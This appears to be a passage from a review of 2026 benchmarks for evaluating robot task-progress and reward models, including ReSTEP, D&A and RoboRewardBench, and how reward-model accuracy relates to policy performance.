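None of the evaluators could indicate that the camera had missed the decisive moment. Their judgments also changed more often when a different camera came first in the input than when the same input was repeated. Liang and colleagues trained no policies on these scores, so their benchmark doesn't show which evaluator would lead to the best robot policy.

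*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on mistakes that the robot corrects. Its dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 recordings of parcel handling and of scanning and storing medicine bottles, with errors such as dropped objects marked frame by frame. Every recording ends in success, so ReSTEP can test responses to setbacks but not to failed endings. A fixed rule sets the progress labels during an error, regardless of how much work the error undid. For example, if progress was at 0.6 and rising by 0.01 per frame, a 20-frame error lowers the label to 0.4.

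According to *D&amp;A* (2026), models without task-specific training commonly make the opposite mistake of reporting progress in attempts that fail. To correct this, the paper has the model describe what happened before grading the description against explicit criteria.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRewardBench, a benchmark of 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. A model grades each attempt from 1 to 5, and its score is the average gap between its grades and the true ones. Real failures were scarce, so Lee and colleagues made many of the negative examples by cutting successful recordings short or pairing them with instructions they didn't fulfil. None of the 22 models did well on all tasks. The two that Lee and colleagues trained for this purpose came first and fourth.

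The RoboReward paper also tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. Across three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the final performance of the policy trained on it. This is the most direct evidence from these benchmarks, but accuracy was measured on recordings from the same three tasks, not on RoboRewardBench. Most of the reward models were also the same network at different stages of training, whereas two differently built models could have equal average errors and very different false optima. On a real robot, training with the larger RoboReward model gave higher success than training with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but lower success than training with rewards from a person.
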